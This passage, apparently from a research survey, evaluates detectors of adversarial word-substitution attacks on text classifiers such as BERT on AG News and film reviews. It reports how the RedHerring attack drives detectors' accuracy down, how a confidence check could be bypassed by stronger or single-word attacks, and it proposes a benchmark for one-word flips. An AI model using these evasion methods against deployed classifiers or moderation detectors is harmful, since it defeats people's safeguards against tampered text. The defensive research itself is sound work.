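|---|---|---|
| WDR | 13% | 39% |
| FGWS | 17% | 65% |
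| UAPAD | 13% | 58% |

The false-alarm rates in the first column are a problem even without an attack. If one story in a thousand were altered, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 13%.

Across AG News and three sets of film reviews, the RedHerring attack lowered accuracy by an average of 39 points for the detectors WDR and UAPAD and 62 points for FGWS. Average drops for individual pairs of dataset and detector ranged from 20 to 71 points, and detectors lost the most accuracy on short texts. Rusert tested BERT only on short film reviews, where WDR's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 16.3%. The classifiers became slightly more accurate, by 2 to 3 points on AG News, because the attack procedure discards any word that would make them misclassify the text.

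Rusert counts all these alarms as false, which is right if the detector's job is to find texts that fool the classifier. But someone had altered the text, so a moderator who cares about tampering might consider the alarms correct.

In one study, three people saw each text together with the classifier's and the detector's labels and judged whether someone had attacked it. The majority agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring texts, 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 87% of unaltered ones. Each group had only 40 texts and the three people agreed only moderately with each other, but the gap between 41% and 87% is too large to be explained by chance.

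Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped little. On short film reviews, its accuracy under a new attack rose by 5 to 9 points but stayed below 17%. Simply ignoring alarms when the classifier's confidence was above 0.9 worked better. On AG News, this raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its detection of PWWS attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%.

The check works only if attacks leave the classifier unsure. Yoo and colleagues' stronger attack stops only when confidence in the wrong label exceeds 0.9, so the check would dismiss every alarm it triggered. A single strong planted word could have the same effect.

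Attackers can also mislead explanations of a classifier's decision, as Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) found in *AdvChar* on AG News and two other datasets.

### When only one word has changed

GPS's gradient ranking located most of the changed words in Yelp reviews with one to six of them, so in that sense a single planted word is easy to find. In heavily altered reviews, attention-based rankings found fewer than 40% of the changed words, while the share found by gradient rankings fell more slowly. Part of any decline is unavoidable, because a list of 20 words can't include 30 changed ones.

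A detector has nine chances to detect an unusual reaction when nine words have changed, but when only one has changed, the whole signal may be a single number among 43. The results for one to six changes are grouped together, so they can't show whether detection gets worse when only one word has changed.

*RTD-Guard* explicitly assumes that misleading a classifier usually takes several coordinated substitutions, but SP-Attack has an 82.7% success rate on AG News with one word. The detector could still work on stories attacked this way if the changed word is among the five word pieces it masks.

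When an attack changes the predicted topic by removing a word, the decisive word is no longer in the text. WDR, GradMask, RTD-Guard and GPS can mask only words that are present, so even a perfect ranking of those words would not help. These detectors should miss such attacks unless the prediction is unstable for some other reason.

Detectors that replace words have a better chance. If an attacker replaced a common topic word with a rare synonym, FGWS might restore the original. Refilling might too, if the language model can infer the topic from the remaining words, but it should fail when those words mislead both the language model and the classifier. RDE doesn't depend on finding any particular word, but it works only if the altered story has an unusual representation.

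It is unclear how many one-word flips work by removing evidence. Even attacks that use near-synonyms sometimes add evidence, as "silly" did in Mosca and colleagues' film review example. Detectors' good results against TextFooler therefore don't show that they can handle flips caused by removing evidence.

### A test for one-word flips on news

None of these benchmarks isolates one-word flips on news. Yoo and colleagues and Colombo and colleagues group altered texts by attack, and the GPS results group them by ranges of changed words. A partial test could reuse the results that Yoo and colleagues published from attacking all 7,600 AG News test stories. The one-word success rates that Xu and colleagues measured suggest that several hundred of TextFooler's successes there changed only one word, but few of those words would be strong topic words such as "Linux".

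A full test on BERT could work like this:

1. Take the AG News test stories that BERT classifies correctly, attack half of them, and leave the other half unaltered.
2. For each attacked story, try every vocabulary word at every position. At the 720 seconds per story that Xu and colleagues needed, 500 stories would take 100 hours. Keep the flips that pass limits on similarity and fluency, and have people check whether the old topic still fits.
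3. Mask the planted word in each altered story, and use the resulting label to sort the flips into flips by adding and flips by removing.
4. Set each detector's threshold on ordinary stories only, at false-alarm rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The lowest rate needs tens of thousands of ordinary stories, which could come from the larger collection of articles from which Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built AG News.
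5. Report the share of flips caught separately for the two kinds.
6. Repeat the comparison with ordinary stories on which BERT is as confident as it is on the altered ones, so that a detector can't succeed just by spotting low confidence.

If masking detectors work by finding the planted word, they should catch most flips caused by adding a word, but flag flips caused by removing one about as often as they flag ordinary stories. Similar results for both kinds of flip would suggest that the detectors mainly react to unstable predictions, in which case their advantage should shrink or disappear in the last step.
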